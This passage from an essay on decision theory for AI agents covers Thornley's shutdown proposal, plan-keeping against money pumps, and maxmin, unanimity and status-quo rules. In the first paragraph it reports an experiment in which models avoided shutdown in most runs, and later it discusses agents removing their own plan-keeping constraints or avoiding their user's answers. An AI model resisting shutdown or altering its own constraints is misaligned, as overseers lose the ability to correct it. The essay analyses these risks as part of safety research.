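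Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how hard it would otherwise be to shut agents down. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models kept solving maths problems after a warning that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated this behaviour in the models they tested by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results don't show that agents would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. He also argues that an agent that cares about people would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing was dangerous.

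These are good reasons not to assume that every agent needs this training. They are weaker reasons to reject the training as a backup, because an agent that doesn't care about people may not respond to such a request the way Thorstad hopes.

### Building in plan-keeping

Thornley's reply to money pumps is simpler for machines than for people. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to stick to a plan merely because one has adopted it. But a designer only needs to know whether an agent can stick to its plans, and Thornley thinks it clearly can.

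This reply also helps agents that give up independence. A designer could train the risk-weighted agent to take the $1 million at node 2 of the fee-paying tree whenever it had planned to. To go on without paying the fee, the agent needed a probability of about 0.71 that it would keep to its plan, and a designer could estimate that probability by running the agent through the tree many times. If the probability were high enough, the agent would not pay the fee, and the main practical objection to dropping independence would no longer apply to it in that tree.

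The two kinds of agent still differ if the training fails. In an unfamiliar decision tree, the risk-weighted agent may go back to choosing as if it had no plan, and its preferences may then rule out the planned option. An agent with gaps may also forget its plan, but its preferences still allow that option. If the agents could modify themselves, a risk-weighted agent that judged its choice at node 2 afresh would have a reason to remove whatever made it keep to its plan. The agent with gaps would have no such reason if its plan was maximal.

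Both agents also need some record of the past. An AI agent that starts each session without a record of earlier ones can't follow a plan that runs across sessions, or avoid options worse than those it turned down in earlier ones.

### Unanimity or the worst case

A designer may care more about what an agent does in one important decision than about what it does over a series of trades. Suppose an agent consults several models, and all but one produce the same estimate of each option's value.

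| Decision | Option | Value on most models | Value on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| First | Risky project | 10 | −100 |
| Second | Do nothing | 0 | −100 |
| Second | Drastic intervention | −10 | −10 |

Under unanimity preferences, the agent may choose either option in both decisions. It may start the risky project although one model predicts disaster, and it may make the drastic intervention although only one model supports it. Adding more varied models makes the agent more permissive, and with enough disagreement among them, its preferences may rule out very little. For example, if the probability of R could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, the agent can't compare X with any sure amount between those numbers.

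The maxmin agent refuses the risky project, and it gives a definite answer unless options tie. This is a large advantage for an AI agent that might cause a disaster. But in the second decision it makes the drastic intervention because of one model, however implausible that model is, so the designer has to be careful about which models to include. Using worst cases only when the unanimity agent can't rank the options doesn't avoid this problem, because that agent then makes the same choices as the maxmin agent.

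A better default may be the one in Bewley's theory, where an agent that lacks a preference stays with the status quo. If the status quo is doing nothing, the agent refuses both the risky project and the drastic intervention. It also refuses the trades that caused trouble earlier. It keeps its 0.50 when a trader offers it X, and if it has kept its ticket and the coin lands heads, it keeps X.

Thornley notes that some choices have no obvious status quo. Doing nothing can also harm people, as it would in the second decision if the dissenting model were right. An agent that applies the rule to each trade separately will keep its 0.45 when it could have reached 0.50 through X. This default is therefore most useful when the status quo is clearly acceptable and people have time to step in.

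### Being hard to exploit and being safe for people

Money pumps test whether an agent loses by its own standards, which may have little to do with what people want. An agent that wants only paperclips may never fall for one, and its skill at avoiding losses could make it more dangerous. Keeping to its plans would help an agent pursue a harmful goal as well as a good one. Requiring unanimity among an agent's models offers no protection if they all share the same mistake about what people value.

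Thornley's proposal has a similar limit. A neutral agent with bad goals can still do harm until someone shuts it down, so its neutrality helps only if people notice the problem and act in time.

The results on free information bear more directly on people's safety. An AI agent that is unsure what its user wants can often ask. But a maxmin agent may pay to avoid the answer, as in the coin example, and an agent with gaps may be permitted to avoid it, though never required to. So the designer of an agent with gaps would need to train it to ask and to follow a good plan for using the answer.
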